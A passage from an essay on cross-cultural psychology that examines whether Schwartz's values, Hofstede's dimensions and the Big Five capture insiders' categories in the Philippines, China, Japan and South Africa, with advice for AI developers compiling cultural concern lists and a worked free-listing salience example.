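A value on the list can also mean something different locally. *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (1995) re-examined the theory with 88 samples from 40 countries and again found that the ten types and the two oppositions were widespread. But in the average sample, about 16% of the values, or around nine of the 56, fell outside their usual type.

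To find out how many of these deviations were real, the researchers compared people's answers on two occasions and split samples randomly in half. A value that is out of place in both halves probably means something different to people there, whereas one that is out of place in only one half is likely due to chance. About two thirds of the deviations came from unreliable measurement, and the other third were specific to the culture. If that proportion holds for single values, a typical sample has about three whose local meaning differs from the usual one. That is a small number, but identifying those values requires studying the culture.

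Schwartz dealt with the problem by scoring only the values whose meaning is stable. The survey, which later grew to 57 values, uses 46 of them to calculate its ten scores. The eleven unscored values include a spiritual life, meaning in life, true friendship, self-respect, health and a sense of belonging. Excluding them makes comparisons between countries fairer. It also means respondents can rate friendship or belonging as supremely important without affecting any of their ten scores.

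### Turkish goals on Schwartz's map

Researchers in Istanbul tried a more demanding test that started from local answers. In *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015) drew on earlier studies in which Turkish respondents answered open questions. In one, 239 students and working people explained why people work, and in another, 71 students and their parents explained what being successful means. From the replies, the researchers developed 23 short descriptions of people with particular goals, such as setting up a family or being trustworthy. They then gave these to 593 university students, along with ten of Schwartz's own items, one for each of his value types.

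Schwartz's circle held up very well. Even a map of the 23 Turkish items alone showed its two broad oppositions, although nobody had written those items with his theory in mind. This is probably better evidence for his structure than the 1994 additions, because respondents themselves supplied the material for the items.

But a new region also appeared next to self-direction. It contained creativity, knowledge, using one's full capacity, enthusiasm and a meaningful life, and the researchers called it "intellectualism". The students rated it higher than any other region, with an average of 5.26 on a six-point scale.

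Part of this region may appear only because the list was short. Schwartz's later work divides self-direction into independent thought and independent action, and the only self-direction item here was about making one's own decisions. Creativity and knowledge might have joined self-direction if the questionnaire had included an item about thought. Meaning and enthusiasm are harder to explain this way, and meaning in life had already been one of the values that fit no region in the spirituality test.

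Openness to change and conservation, which should conflict, correlated positively among these students (0.23). Some people rate everything highly, and Schwartz warns that this makes most values correlate positively unless researchers correct for it. This habit may explain some of the Turkish result, although the other pair of opposing values still had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11). Tevrüz and colleagues suggest that many Turkish students see no contradiction between being progressive and being attached to family.

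They also noticed that none of the local goals about success grouped specifically with Schwartz's achievement item, which describes someone who wants to be admired. In Turkey, they argue, success feels real when it makes one's family proud. If so, Turkish students would recognise the heading "achievement", but the question under it misses what they mean by the word. All the local items concerned work and success, so we can't tell from the study what an open question about the rest of life would have turned up.

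### Finer divisions of the same circle

Schwartz has since refined the list, and *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) presents a version with 19 values. Most of them split an older type, but two are new categories: face, which means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation, and humility, which means recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. The older survey had a single item for each, with face under power and humility under tradition.

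Schwartz now says that researchers can divide the circle into as many or as few values as they find useful. This makes the theory more flexible but its completeness harder to test, because researchers can fit in a new value, such as intellectualism, by dividing one segment further. It also weakens the argument that ten is the natural number of values. A developer who adopts the ten types in a society where people worry a great deal about losing face would be using a list that Schwartz has since refined.

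### What a short questionnaire leaves out

Few surveys have room for 57 questions. The European Social Survey allowed Schwartz 21, and he used three for universalism and two for each of the other value types. The World Values Survey used ten, one per type. AI researchers often test models with these short forms, so a model's "Schwartz profile" may be based on one or two questions for each value.

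In *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types*, de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues (2022) examined whether Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire covers everything on Rokeach's older list of values. They gave both to 453 social science students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa. They looked for groups of items whose ratings rose and fell together within each questionnaire, then for larger groupings across both. Of the five larger groupings, three combined material from both questionnaires, one came only from Schwartz's, and one came only from Rokeach's. The Rokeach-only grouping contained six values that Schwartz's questionnaire did not cover: self-respect, wisdom, broadminded, independent, imaginative and courageous.

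The short form covers some of these values better than the statistics suggest. Its questions about being creative, listening to people who are different and making one's own decisions come close to imaginative, broadminded and independent. Rokeach's items were single words and Schwartz's were descriptions of people, and items may group together partly because they share a format.

De Wet and colleagues say the 56-item survey contains all six values, and they expect it to pass their test. That seems right for wisdom, which the long survey scores under universalism and the short form drops. It is doubtful for courage, because Rokeach's item meant standing up for one's beliefs, and the nearest item in Schwartz's survey is "daring", explained as seeking adventure and risk. Self-respect is in the long survey but is one of the eleven values left out of the scores. The researchers also excluded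 Rokeach's "salvation" because students without a Protestant background might struggle to relate to it, so they did not test the most distinctly religious value on his list.

Comparing the values behind each score in the long survey with the questions in the 21-item form shows the effect of shortening most clearly.

| Value type | Long survey | 21-item form |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Politeness, obedience, self-discipline, honouring parents and elders | Following rules; behaving properly |
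| Security | Family security, national security, social order, cleanliness, returning favours | Avoiding danger; a state strong enough to defend its citizens |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness, honesty, forgiveness, loyalty, responsibility | Helping the people around one; loyalty to friends |
| Tradition | Humility, accepting one's portion in life, devoutness, respect for tradition, moderation | Being humble and modest; following the customs of one's religion or family |

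The short form omits honouring parents and elders, family security, and returning favours. It can still estimate how much a person values conformity, provided that people who honour their parents also tend to follow rules. Schwartz chose questions partly because answers to them had correlated consistently in earlier studies. But a devoted daughter might ignore petty regulations, in which case her score will be misleading and nothing in the data will reveal the error.

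With so few questions, the wording of each one matters a lot. In Schwartz's proposal for the European survey, one of the two tradition questions described a person who finds religious belief important and tries to do what their religion requires. The version that de Wet and colleagues used described someone who follows customs handed down by their religion or family. The woman in Osaka would probably say the first person is nothing like her and the second is very much like her, so half of her tradition score would depend on which version she got.

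## The case for categories named by insiders

Better wording can make Schwartz's "tradition" include the woman in Osaka again, but only because his list already has a heading close to what she cares about. Indigenous psychologists, who build theories from a particular culture's own concepts, doubt that outsiders' lists will reliably have such a heading. A concept that organises much of life in one society may be missing from a list written in another, and people filling in the questionnaire have no way to report that it is missing. In these psychologists' view, members of the culture have to name the categories before anyone writes a question.

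### One idea behind many Filipino values

The Philippines has one of the strongest traditions of indigenous psychology. *The Development of a Filipino Indigenous Psychology* (Gastardo-Conaco, 2005) describes the American psychology it reacted against. Agustin Alonzo came home from Chicago in 1925 with a doctorate in experimental psychology, and for decades afterwards Filipino students learned the subject in English from American textbooks. Virgilio Enriquez returned with an American doctorate in 1971, to a campus in revolt against President Ferdinand Marcos and his American backers. He questioned whether Western concepts and methods were valid for Filipinos, and called for a *Sikolohiyang Pilipino*, or Filipino psychology.

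*Sikolohiyang Pilipino (Filipino psychology)* (Pe-Pua and Protacio-Marcelino, 2000) defines its subject as a psychology based on Filipinos' own experience, thought and orientation, which makes full use of their culture and language. The association Enriquez founded in 1976 still hoped for a universal psychology, and he wanted Filipino concepts to help shape it. He did not reject Western science.

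Language matters so much to the movement because translation can hide how concepts are connected. *Hiya* usually becomes "shame" in English, *utang na loob* becomes "debt of gratitude", and *pakikisama* becomes "getting along with others". A reader who knows only the English words sees three separate traits and might reasonably put most of them under conformity. Enriquez thought all three expressed a deeper concept, *kapwa*. This common Tagalog word is often translated as "others", but it also includes the speaker. De Guia, who has written a book about the concept, calls it "the including self".

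Teaching material from UP Manila, a campus of the University of the Philippines, sets out his model like this:

| Part of the model | Values |
|---|---|
| Core | *Kapwa* (shared identity) |
| Surface values that accommodate others | *Hiya* (propriety, dignity), *utang na loob* (gratitude, solidarity), *pakikisama* (companionship, esteem) |
| Surface values that confront others | *Bahala na* (determination), *sama ng loob* (resentment), *lakas ng loob* (guts), *pakikibaka* (resistance) |
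| Values for society | *Karangalan* (dignity), *katarungan* (justice), *kalayaan* (freedom) |

Suppose a tired office worker in Manila goes out with colleagues because the colleagues want company. The next morning, the worker confronts a manager who has underpaid one of them. In Enriquez's model, both acts can come from *kapwa*. On Schwartz's circle, going out looks like conformity, while confronting the manager looks more like universalism or self-direction.

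*Kapwa* also covers both concern for people close to oneself and concern for everyone, which Schwartz separates as benevolence and universalism. Filipinos make a similar distinction between *hindi ibang tao* ("one of us") and *ibang tao* (an outsider). But according to MentalHealthPH's *MALAYA*, Enriquez held that people should treat both as *kapwa*.

No heading on Schwartz's circle would lead someone writing questions for Filipinos to ask what people owe a stranger because of a shared identity. Schwartz could reply that benevolence and universalism sit next to each other on the circle, and that one idea can lead people to pursue different goals at different times. That is a fair defence of the circle as a map of goals, but it is less helpful to the question writer.

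*Kapwa* is probably a real insider category and not just a theorist's invention. Inquirer's *What it really means to be 'kapwa'* gives the example of people who see someone being hurt online and ask whether that is the right way to treat one's *kapwa*. *Understanding Pakikipagkapwa Through Analytics* (Tiangco, Panlilio and colleagues, 2024) describes *pakikipagkapwa*, the related word for this sense of a shared inner self, as an important part of how Filipinos are brought up.

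It is much less clear that *kapwa* is the root of all the other values. Gastardo-Conaco, a psychologist at the University of the Philippines, writes that Enriquez's ideas were "almost dogma" while he was alive. His followers passed them on with hardly any changes and little empirical support, and few dared to challenge him. Colleagues who questioned the details got an acknowledgement but no systematic answer. Because *kapwa* covers both going along with a group and resisting it, the concept badly needs a test that it could fail, like the one Schwartz set for his ten types. *Kapwa* is also a Tagalog word in a country with well over a hundred languages, so some Filipinos could object that Enriquez's categories are an outsider's too.

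### The Chinese Value Survey

In the 1980s, researchers tried to find out how much difference it makes to start from insiders' values. They were responding to the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social scientist who had analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 countries. He found four dimensions on which countries differed:

- power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal
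- uncertainty avoidance, or how uncomfortable people are with unclear situations
- individualism as against collectivism
- masculinity as against femininity, by which he meant roughly competition as against care and modesty

Michael Bond, a Canadian psychologist in Hong Kong, had data on how students in nine countries rated Rokeach's values. When he analysed the data by country, he found four dimensions, each correlated with one of Hofstede's four. The two men were pleased by the match but also suspicious. Hofstede recalled in a 2014 keynote that they wondered whether the results were similar because the researchers had similar Western minds.

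Bond worked with Chinese colleagues on a questionnaire with a deliberately Chinese bias. According to Knowledge Jump's *Long-Term vs Short-Term Orientation*, he asked Chinese social scientists to list at least ten basic values for Chinese people. The resulting Chinese Value Survey had 40 items, including thrift, having a sense of shame, and filial piety, which covers obeying one's parents, supporting them financially and honouring one's ancestors.

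Bond's collaborators gave the survey to university students in 22 countries. Hofstede's keynote says 23, because the team later added mainland China.

The researchers averaged the ratings within each country, then looked for items whose averages rose and fell together across countries. This is an ecological factor analysis, which compares countries rather than individuals. They found four groups of items, or factors, and named them integration (which included tolerance and harmony with others), human-heartedness (kindness and courtesy), moral discipline (moderation and having few desires) and Confucian work dynamism.

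The first three correlated strongly with Hofstede's power distance, individualism and masculinity. Confucian work dynamism did not match any of his dimensions. Countries at one end gave relatively high ratings to thrift, persistence, ordering relationships by status and having a sense of shame. Countries at the other end gave relatively high ratings to personal steadiness, protecting one's face, respect for tradition, and returning greetings, favours and gifts. A country's position on this dimension correlated 0.70 with its economic growth from 1965 to 1984.

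The correlation with economic growth made the dimension famous, but it is not very strong evidence. With only 22 countries, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.87. Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea ranked highest, and they had much else in common that could explain their growth. A value can also predict growth without mattering to the people who hold it. The correlation is mainly useful as a sign that the fourth factor was not just noise.

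This study offers considerable support for a universal list. Although Chinese scholars chose the items, three of the four factors resembled ones that a Dutch researcher had found in IBM's staff surveys. That resemblance would be very unlikely if cultures had nothing in common.

The fourth factor supports using insiders' categories, since two Western questionnaires had missed it. But nothing in the Chinese list corresponded to uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede thought each survey had missed a dimension "because the relevant questions were not included", and that the two missing dimensions were just as important as the others. So insiders' lists can miss things too, and researchers who start from one still need to check it against others.

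Michael Minkov, a colleague of Hofstede's, later found a good substitute for the Chinese dimension in World Values Survey data from 1995 to 2004, which extended the dimension to more than 90 countries. An outsiders' survey could therefore measure the dimension well once someone knew to look for it, so insiders were more important for the idea than for the measurement. Similarly, a language model developer could have all the necessary questions in the World Values Survey and still not see which of them belong together.

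### Room for every item

Schwartz replied to the Chinese survey that virtually all its items fit his ten types. He was probably right, but a list can cover every item and still not capture how the items group together.

Three items that the Chinese survey grouped at the same end of Confucian work dynamism have close equivalents in Schwartz's survey. His results put preserving one's public image under power, respect for tradition under tradition, and returning favours under security. His survey has no item for thrift or a sense of shame, although he could assign each to one of his value types if someone added them.

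This does not refute Schwartz's theory, because his ten types describe how values go together in individuals' minds, and he says himself that comparing countries produces different dimensions. Suppose thrifty people are no more persistent than their neighbours in any country, but countries with high average ratings for thrift also have high average ratings for persistence. A comparison of countries would then group the two values together, but a map of individuals would not.

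A fairer test of Schwartz's theory is whether his circle of values describes individual Chinese people, and the results are mixed but mostly favourable. *The circular structure of values* re-analysed six Chinese samples from earlier research. The maps looked as the theory predicts, but five of the six samples fitted it relatively badly by statistical measures. A new study of 10,652 Chinese college students showed a good fit.

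The Chinese survey works less well for individuals. Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022) gave it to 813 people in German, 404 in English and 331 in Chinese. The best model they found kept only 29 of the 40 items, had two factors instead of four, and still did not fit as well as they wanted. This suggests that the four factors are useful for comparing countries but a poor guide to how a person in Taipei thinks about values.

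Neither set of headings is clearly the one that Chinese people use, and the choice between them affects which questions get written. At many Chinese weddings, guests give cash in a red envelope, and the family records the sum so it can return a suitable amount later. The sum affects the guest's face, repays an earlier gift and follows custom, all at the same time. A developer who works through Schwartz's types might write separate questions about public image, favours and tradition, but none about how much to put in the envelope.

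### A Chinese critic of the Confucian dimension

Chinese scholars supplied the 40 values, but a statistical procedure grouped them, using ratings from students, most of whom were not Chinese. Hofstede then renamed Confucian work dynamism "long-term versus short-term orientation" and added it to his model as a fifth dimension.

Tony Fang, a Chinese-born management scholar at Stockholm University, rejected the result. In *A Critique of Hofstede's Fifth National Culture Dimension* (2003), he argued that the dimension has a basic philosophical flaw because it opposes values that Chinese people see as interrelated. It puts a sense of shame at one end and protecting one's face at the other, but to a Chinese reader the two are closely connected, since people who have a sense of shame care about their face. Fang appealed to the principle of yin and yang, in which opposites contain and complete each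 other. He also objected to treating one end as positive and the other as negative, because every Confucian value can have good and bad sides.

He also complained that many of the 40 items overlapped, some of the English translations were inaccurate, and students are not typical of their countries. He concluded that the dimension was of doubtful use.

Hofstede has a reasonable defence against the main objection. A dimension only shows that countries which rate some items relatively highly tend to rate others relatively low, whether or not anyone thinks of its two ends as opposites. Fang's argument from Chinese philosophy cannot show that this pattern is absent from the data. But it does count against reading the pattern as a description of Chinese thought, and the word "Confucian" in the name encourages that reading.

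Fang's criticism also suggests that using insiders does not settle the matter, since both Fang and the scholars who supplied the values were insiders, and Fang rejected the result. A developer who asks for "the Chinese view" of which values belong together will get different answers from different Chinese scholars. Enriquez faced less open opposition, but Gastardo-Conaco's account suggests that this was partly because his followers were reluctant to contradict him. It is therefore worth checking whether insiders who seem to agree felt free to object.

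### What ordinary people call immoral

All of these insiders were academics with theories of their own to defend. Researchers can also ask people without a theory for examples, as Buchtel, Guan and colleagues did for immorality in *Immorality East and West* (2015). Many Western psychologists hold that moral judgements are fundamentally about harm. But in the Confucian tradition, people develop a good character largely through courteous and fitting behaviour, so the researchers expected Chinese people to connect immorality with being uncivilised.

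Researchers asked 609 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The students gave 1,259 usable examples. Killing was among the ten most common kinds of example for Canadians and Australians, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Spitting in the street showed the opposite pattern.

Perhaps the Chinese students had simply not thought of murder. To check, the researchers showed 480 new participants the same 26 acts, drawn from the most common examples, and asked whether each was immoral, wrong in some other way, or not wrong at all. The difference remained:

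| Act | Beijing students who called it immoral | Canadian and Australian students who called it immoral |
|---|---|---|
| Spitting on a public street | 70% | 11% |
| Killing a person | 42% | 81% |

The other 58% of students in Beijing said that killing was wrong but that "immoral" was not the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students saw murder as a matter for the law, and as too extreme to be a question of good character. Quoting the 42% without mentioning the third option would badly misrepresent Chinese opinion, and a model trained on the figure alone could learn the same false picture.

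In the last study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. Among the Americans, harm ratings correlated strongly with how many of them called an act immoral (0.92). Among the Chinese participants, that correlation was only 0.27, while the correlation between incivility ratings and immorality was 0.83. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful (0.80) but disagreed about which were immoral, so a survey that asked only about harm would have made them look much the same.

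The researchers checked whether the Chinese word *bu daode* means "immoral". They asked 16 bilingual students to translate "immoral", and 15 wrote *bu daode*. Another 31 were asked to choose between it and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*. Students in Hong Kong, who answered in Chinese, also fell between the Beijing students and the Westerners, so the wording alone cannot explain the results.

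But dictionaries and bilingual speakers can agree on the nearest equivalent even when there is no exact one. Buchtel and colleagues admit that the two words may not express the same concept, and suggest there may be no universal category of "moral" rules. *Moralization East and West*, a later comparison of Chinese, Americans and Lithuanians, began from the hypothesis that Chinese people do not separate moral rules from rules of civilised behaviour. If that is right, a list with separate headings for morality and manners makes a distinction that Chinese people do not, however good the translation.

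This is probably the best evidence for asking insiders first, because the participants supplied the acts and a second group confirmed the pattern. However, both outsiders and insiders shaped the categories. The researchers chose to ask about immorality, and the lead author and trilingual assistants sorted the examples into 46 groups. The participants in the opening study were also all students, whose views on acts such as spitting may differ from those of older people.

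CultureSPA used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, in which respondents judge whether acts such as cheating on taxes, taking a bribe, stealing and violence against others can be justified. The survey has no such question about spitting in the street, which seven in ten of the Beijing students called immoral.

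## The case for correcting an outside list with insiders

A survey designer who reads about the Beijing students can add a question about spitting. John Berry, whose term "imposed etic" describes categories that researchers apply abroad without checking, wanted to make such corrections a regular part of comparative research. His method lets researchers start with an outsider's list, as long as study from inside each culture can change it before they compare results.

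### Berry's sequence

Berry proposed the method in 1969 and set it out again in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics* (1989). Some psychologists studied one culture intensively while others compared many, and Berry used Pike's concepts of emic and etic to make both kinds of work stages of one project.

Suppose a psychologist in Toronto wants to compare what people in Canada and China expect of a good son or daughter.

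1. She begins with an imposed etic. She thinks of good children as loving and respecting their parents, so she drafts questions about love and respect.
2. She studies each country in its own terms. In China, she learns that good children also look after their parents in old age. She has to do the same work in Canada, because her idea may not fit her neighbours either.
3. She compares the two descriptions to see where they overlap.
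4. She keeps the overlap, love and respect, as a derived etic, and writes questions about it that suit both countries.

Her final category may be very close to her first idea, but she now has evidence that it fits both places. She keeps the duty to care for ageing parents in her description of China but leaves it out of the comparison, because only one of the two groups counts it as part of being a good child. If the two descriptions had not overlapped at all, she could not have compared them.

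Adding a third country can shrink the overlap but can't enlarge it, so a category that has to fit dozens of countries may cover very little. Some concerns matter in several cultures but not all. For example, burning incense for ancestors is common in both Japan and Vietnam, but the method, if applied strictly, would drop it once the United States was added to the study.

Researchers disagree about whether the outsider's idea should come first. *Culture + Behaviour + Comparison = Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Berry, 2016) describes the field as "cultural first, then psychological, and then comparative", and calls for researchers to read ethnographies and do fieldwork before they form hypotheses. *An emic-etic-emic research cycle* (Galperin, 2022) proposes a cycle that begins and ends with insiders.

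### Construct bias

The Toronto psychologist's first questionnaire had what the cross-cultural psychologists Fons van de Vijver and Kwok Leung call construct bias. In *Capturing Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, van de Vijver (2011) explains that a concept can differ between cultures, usually because the behaviours that make it up overlap only partly. His example is filial piety, which is broader in China than in the West because it includes caring for elderly parents. A Chinese man who adored his parents but left them to fend for themselves would score high on filial piety if the questionnaire covered only love and respect.

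Construct bias is harder to repair than a fault in a single question. If a geography test for pupils across the European Union asks for the capital of Belgium, Belgian pupils have an unfair advantage, and the examiner can replace the question. Statistical checks are good at finding such faults, and they can also show that answers to a set of questions correlate differently in two countries. But they work only on answers already collected, so they can't supply a missing question. Van de Vijver therefore recommends local surveys, focus groups or in-depth interviews to find out what people associate with a concept.

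He describes a study of depression among Shona speakers in Zimbabwe that did this. Patients most often reported headaches and fatigue, and many blamed *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much", along with supernatural causes and social stress. When interviewers asked about their thoughts and feelings, most patients readily described cognitive and emotional symptoms too. The Western concept of depression partly fitted these patients, and the interviews showed what it lacked.

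### A gap in the standard model of personality

The best evidence that insiders can add to a well-tested outside list comes from research on personality. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the five-factor model, or Big Five: neuroticism (a tendency towards distress), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Personality traits are not cultural concerns, so this research offers evidence about the method but not a list that developers could use.

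Psychologists in Hong Kong and mainland China built the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory from local material. They collected descriptions of people from contemporary novels, proverbs and earlier Chinese research, and asked professionals and people in the street to describe themselves and others. The finished inventory had 510 yes-or-no statements and was standardised on 2,444 people. Some of its scales had no counterpart in imported tests. One measures *ren qing*, the exchange of favours and affection according to implicit rules. This fits the red envelopes at a Chinese wedding much better than any of Schwartz's headings.

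In *Indigenous Chinese Personality Constructs* (2001), Cheung, Leung and colleagues gave the inventory and a 240-item Big Five questionnaire to 279 students in Beijing and Guangzhou. A factor analysis of the two tests together produced six groups of scales. Four groups contained both Chinese and imported scales and resembled neuroticism, conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. A fifth contained only Chinese scales, including *ren qing*, harmony and face, and the researchers named it Interpersonal Relatedness.

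The number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. The researchers tried four to seven groups and preferred six because that result was easiest to interpret. Six groups accounted for 50% of the variation in scores, slightly more than the 46.7% for five.

A second study, of 372 managers in Guangzhou, gave stronger support. A model with Interpersonal Relatedness as a separate factor fit their answers better than one that divided its scales among the Big Five. Together, the managers' Big Five scores explained only 8% of the variation in harmony, 8% in *ren qing* and 13% in face. The scales were fairly noisy, which lowers these percentages, but probably not by enough to explain why they are so small.

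To see whether the factor existed outside China, the researchers tested 273 students in Hawaii. The six-factor model again fitted better than the five-factor one, though less well than it had among the managers. When the researchers allowed only five factors, the four Chinese scales spread across three of the Big Five in Hawaii, whereas three of them had stayed together in Guangzhou. About three in five of the students in Hawaii reported an Asian background, so the study is weak evidence about Western populations.

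*The South African Personality Inventory (SAPI)* (Fetvadjiev, Meiring and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers have since found the Interpersonal Relatedness factor in other samples outside China, including in the United States. But it is not always a separate factor in Chinese data. *Mapping Chinese personality* (Yik, 2023) describes a 2008 analysis of data from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan in which Interpersonal Relatedness items shared a factor with items about dependability and conscientiousness. The Big Five probably describes these traits poorly, but the evidence that they form a sixth dimension of personality seems weaker.

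The Chinese inventory had a gap too. In the student study, the sixth group contained only imported scales, mostly about openness. Cheung and colleagues suggest that openness may not have stood out in Chinese daily life, or that they had overlooked it. Cheung, Cheung and colleagues later wrote six openness scales suited to Chinese respondents and tested them on 1,911 adults (*Relevance of openness as a personality dimension in Chinese culture*). The new scales merged with the inventory's existing factors, so the adults could apparently describe themselves in these terms but did not treat openness as a separate category.

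The team building the inventory discarded ordinary statements that more than 90% or fewer than 10% of people endorsed. This routine step makes sense for a personality test, which has to distinguish between people, but it would be a mistake in a list of cultural concerns because it would remove whatever nearly everyone in the culture agrees on. CultureSPA's filter has a similar fault, since it discards answers that match the model's default.

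### Interviews in eleven languages

The South African Personality Inventory began with interviews of ordinary speakers. Psychologists often collect personality words from dictionaries, but Meiring, Nel and colleagues point out in *Development of the South African Personality Inventory* that this works badly for languages with few reference works, which probably includes most of the world's languages. Nel, Valchev and colleagues instead interviewed 1,216 people across the country's 11 official language groups for *Exploring the Personality Structure in the 11 Languages of South Africa*. Interviewers asked people, in their own language, to describe themselves and nine others they knew well.

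The team translated the replies into English and sorted them into 188 narrow traits and nine broad clusters. They wrote 2,574 items and eventually kept 146. Fetvadjiev and colleagues gave these, in English, to 1,364 students and other adults from South Africa's four main ethnic groups. Four of the six resulting factors resembled neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The other two were a positive social factor, which covered supporting people, guiding them and keeping the peace, and a negative one, which covered hostility, deceit and picking fights. All six were similar across the four groups and appeared again among another 409 students.

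The evidence is less clear on whether the social factors are new. When 220 White students took both this inventory and a Big Five test developed in South Africa, a joint analysis separated the two social factors from the Big Five. But the Big Five also predicted them moderately well, explaining 41% of the variation in the positive factor and 26% in the negative one (the squares of the multiple correlations, 0.64 and 0.51).

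Researchers studying local personality concepts in the Philippines and Mexico treated any correlation above 0.40 as a large overlap, and concluded that the Big Five covered those concepts fairly well. Fetvadjiev and colleagues make a good case that this threshold is too low. Agreeableness is itself one of the Big Five, but its correlation with the other four factors was 0.53, so it would also count as a large overlap. They propose calling a factor redundant only if the Big Five explains at least 75% of its variation. That seems too strict, since measurement error alone could keep a largely redundant scale below 75%.

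The choice of White students also matters, because the correlations between the two tests were on average 0.10 higher in a smaller sample of 102 Black students. The inventory therefore seems to add less to the Big Five for Black students, even though nine of the 11 languages it draws on are Bantu languages spoken mainly by Black South Africans. Fetvadjiev and colleagues tested the inventory only within South Africa and call for research in other cultures.

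Even so, two projects that began with very different material both found that the Big Five doesn't adequately cover how people treat one another. The projects weren't entirely independent, since Leung worked on the Chinese study and van de Vijver on the South African one, but their agreement makes it less likely that either result was a quirk of one questionnaire.

### A model's list as the first draft

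A language model can carry out Berry's first step in minutes. Its list of topics for Japan would be an imposed etic, and the developer would then need to find out how people in Japan categorize the same subject matter.

The South African interviews are a useful guide to correcting the list. The interviewers asked about ten real people instead of asking for a list of important traits, and the traits came up in the descriptions. An interviewer in Osaka could similarly ask about the last funeral someone attended, what the family argued over, and what a foreign guest would have got wrong. The interviews should be in the local language and include people who are neither students nor academics. Insiders should also group the concerns themselves, because an outsider is likely to bring back the original headings.

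The developer can then compare the two lists. Insiders may recognise one of the model's topics as it stands, divide it differently, or find it irrelevant, and they will probably raise topics that the model missed. A second group of insiders should check the revised list, since the first group may have had unusual concerns.

At this point a developer should depart from Berry. A psychologist comparing countries can reasonably set aside whatever belongs to only one of them, but a developer who wants to serve people in Japan needs that material. The South African team discarded 181 translated items that used idiomatic expressions or were otherwise hard to understand, and another 100 that were too long in at least one language. This made the inventory fairer across languages, but it may have removed some distinctive local ways of describing people. A developer could keep a shared list for comparing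 the model's performance across countries and a local list for each culture, though scores on the local lists would not be comparable.

The insider step is also expensive, and outside lists stay in use partly because they are convenient. In *Measuring Chinese Personality in 8 Minutes*, Yik, Kwok and De Roover (2026) evaluated a short Big Five questionnaire in three Chinese samples, 25 years after Cheung and colleagues asked whether the five factors were complete.

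### Does the first list anchor the answers?

The main objection to starting with a model's list is that it may influence what insiders say. People's answers stay close to whatever starting point they are given, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If an interviewer shows the woman in Osaka a heading such as "religious values" and asks what is missing, she may suggest temples, or nothing, and never mention her parents' grave.

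Schwartz's collaborators had his 56 values in front of them when they proposed additions, and almost everything they added fitted his existing types. The Chinese psychologists started from novels and conversations and found a group of traits missing from the Big Five. Anchoring could explain this difference, but Schwartz's list may simply have been more complete.

Researchers can be anchored too. The South African team did not start from the Big Five, yet four of its nine clusters were conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and emotional stability, which is neuroticism reversed. Fetvadjiev and colleagues argue that finding these traits in open interviews is much stronger evidence that they are universal than finding them with a questionnaire designed to measure them. They are probably right, but the psychologists who sorted the interviews knew the Big Five well. A language model that sorted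 interview transcripts could favour its own headings in the same way.

The best protection is to interview insiders before they see the model's list, and to have people who haven't seen it sort the replies. Van de Vijver and Leung recommend a similar method, which they call the convergence approach. Researchers in each culture develop their own questionnaire, and people in every culture then answer all the questionnaires. Cheung and colleagues present their study as an example.

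Insiders should still see the model's list afterwards, because people leave things out when they talk freely. For instance, the Chinese students in Buchtel and colleagues' study rarely mentioned killing until someone asked about it. Showing the list at the end of an interview can catch such omissions without influencing the earlier answers.

Developers could measure the anchoring effect by randomly showing half of the insiders the model's list at the start and the other half only at the end. They would then count the concerns each half raised that were not on the list. If the counts were about the same, developers could safely use the quicker method of asking insiders to correct a draft.

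## How to test whether a list of concerns is complete

When insiders add concerns to a model's list, developers learn that the list had gaps, but not how serious the gaps were or how many remain. To find out, they need the insiders' own list, a measure of how prominent each item is, and an estimate of how many concerns nobody has mentioned yet.

Anthropologists have used free listing since the early 1980s. An interviewer asks people to name everything they can think of in some domain, such as illnesses or things that mothers do, and writes down the answers in order. Items that many people name, and name early, count as salient. Keddem, Barg and Frasso (2021) write in *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* that an interview can take as little as five minutes. They recommend starting with a practice question, such as naming animals, because people are not used to answering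 in lists.

*More Similar than Different*, a study of how Latino immigrants in Florida understand depression, sets out the assumptions behind free listing: people name familiar things first, those who know more about a subject list more, and frequently listed items are locally prominent. These assumptions concern familiarity, not importance. People asked to name birds usually think of robins before penguins, but not because they care more about robins. The interviewer therefore has to ask about concerns directly. For example, "What does a family have to get right after a death?" is a better question than "What comes to mind when you think of funerals?"

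### Smith's S

The usual measure of salience is Smith's *S*. If a respondent lists *n* items, the item in position *k* scores (*n* − *k* + 1)/*n*, so the first item always scores 1. The researcher averages an item's scores over all *N* respondents, counting zero for anyone who did not name it:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_i - k_i + 1}{n_i}$$

Suppose five people in Osaka answer the question about what a family has to get right after a death. These lists are invented:

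1. Family grave, incense, condolence money, household altar
2. Condolence money, family grave, incense, inheritance
3. Family grave, household altar
4. Incense, family grave, condolence money, Buddhist name for the dead
5. Condolence money, care of the widowed parent

Condolence money is the cash that mourners bring to a funeral, which the family later acknowledges with gifts. The scores are:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | *S* |
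|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family grave | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Condolence money | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Incense | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Household altar | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Care of the widowed parent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Inheritance | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
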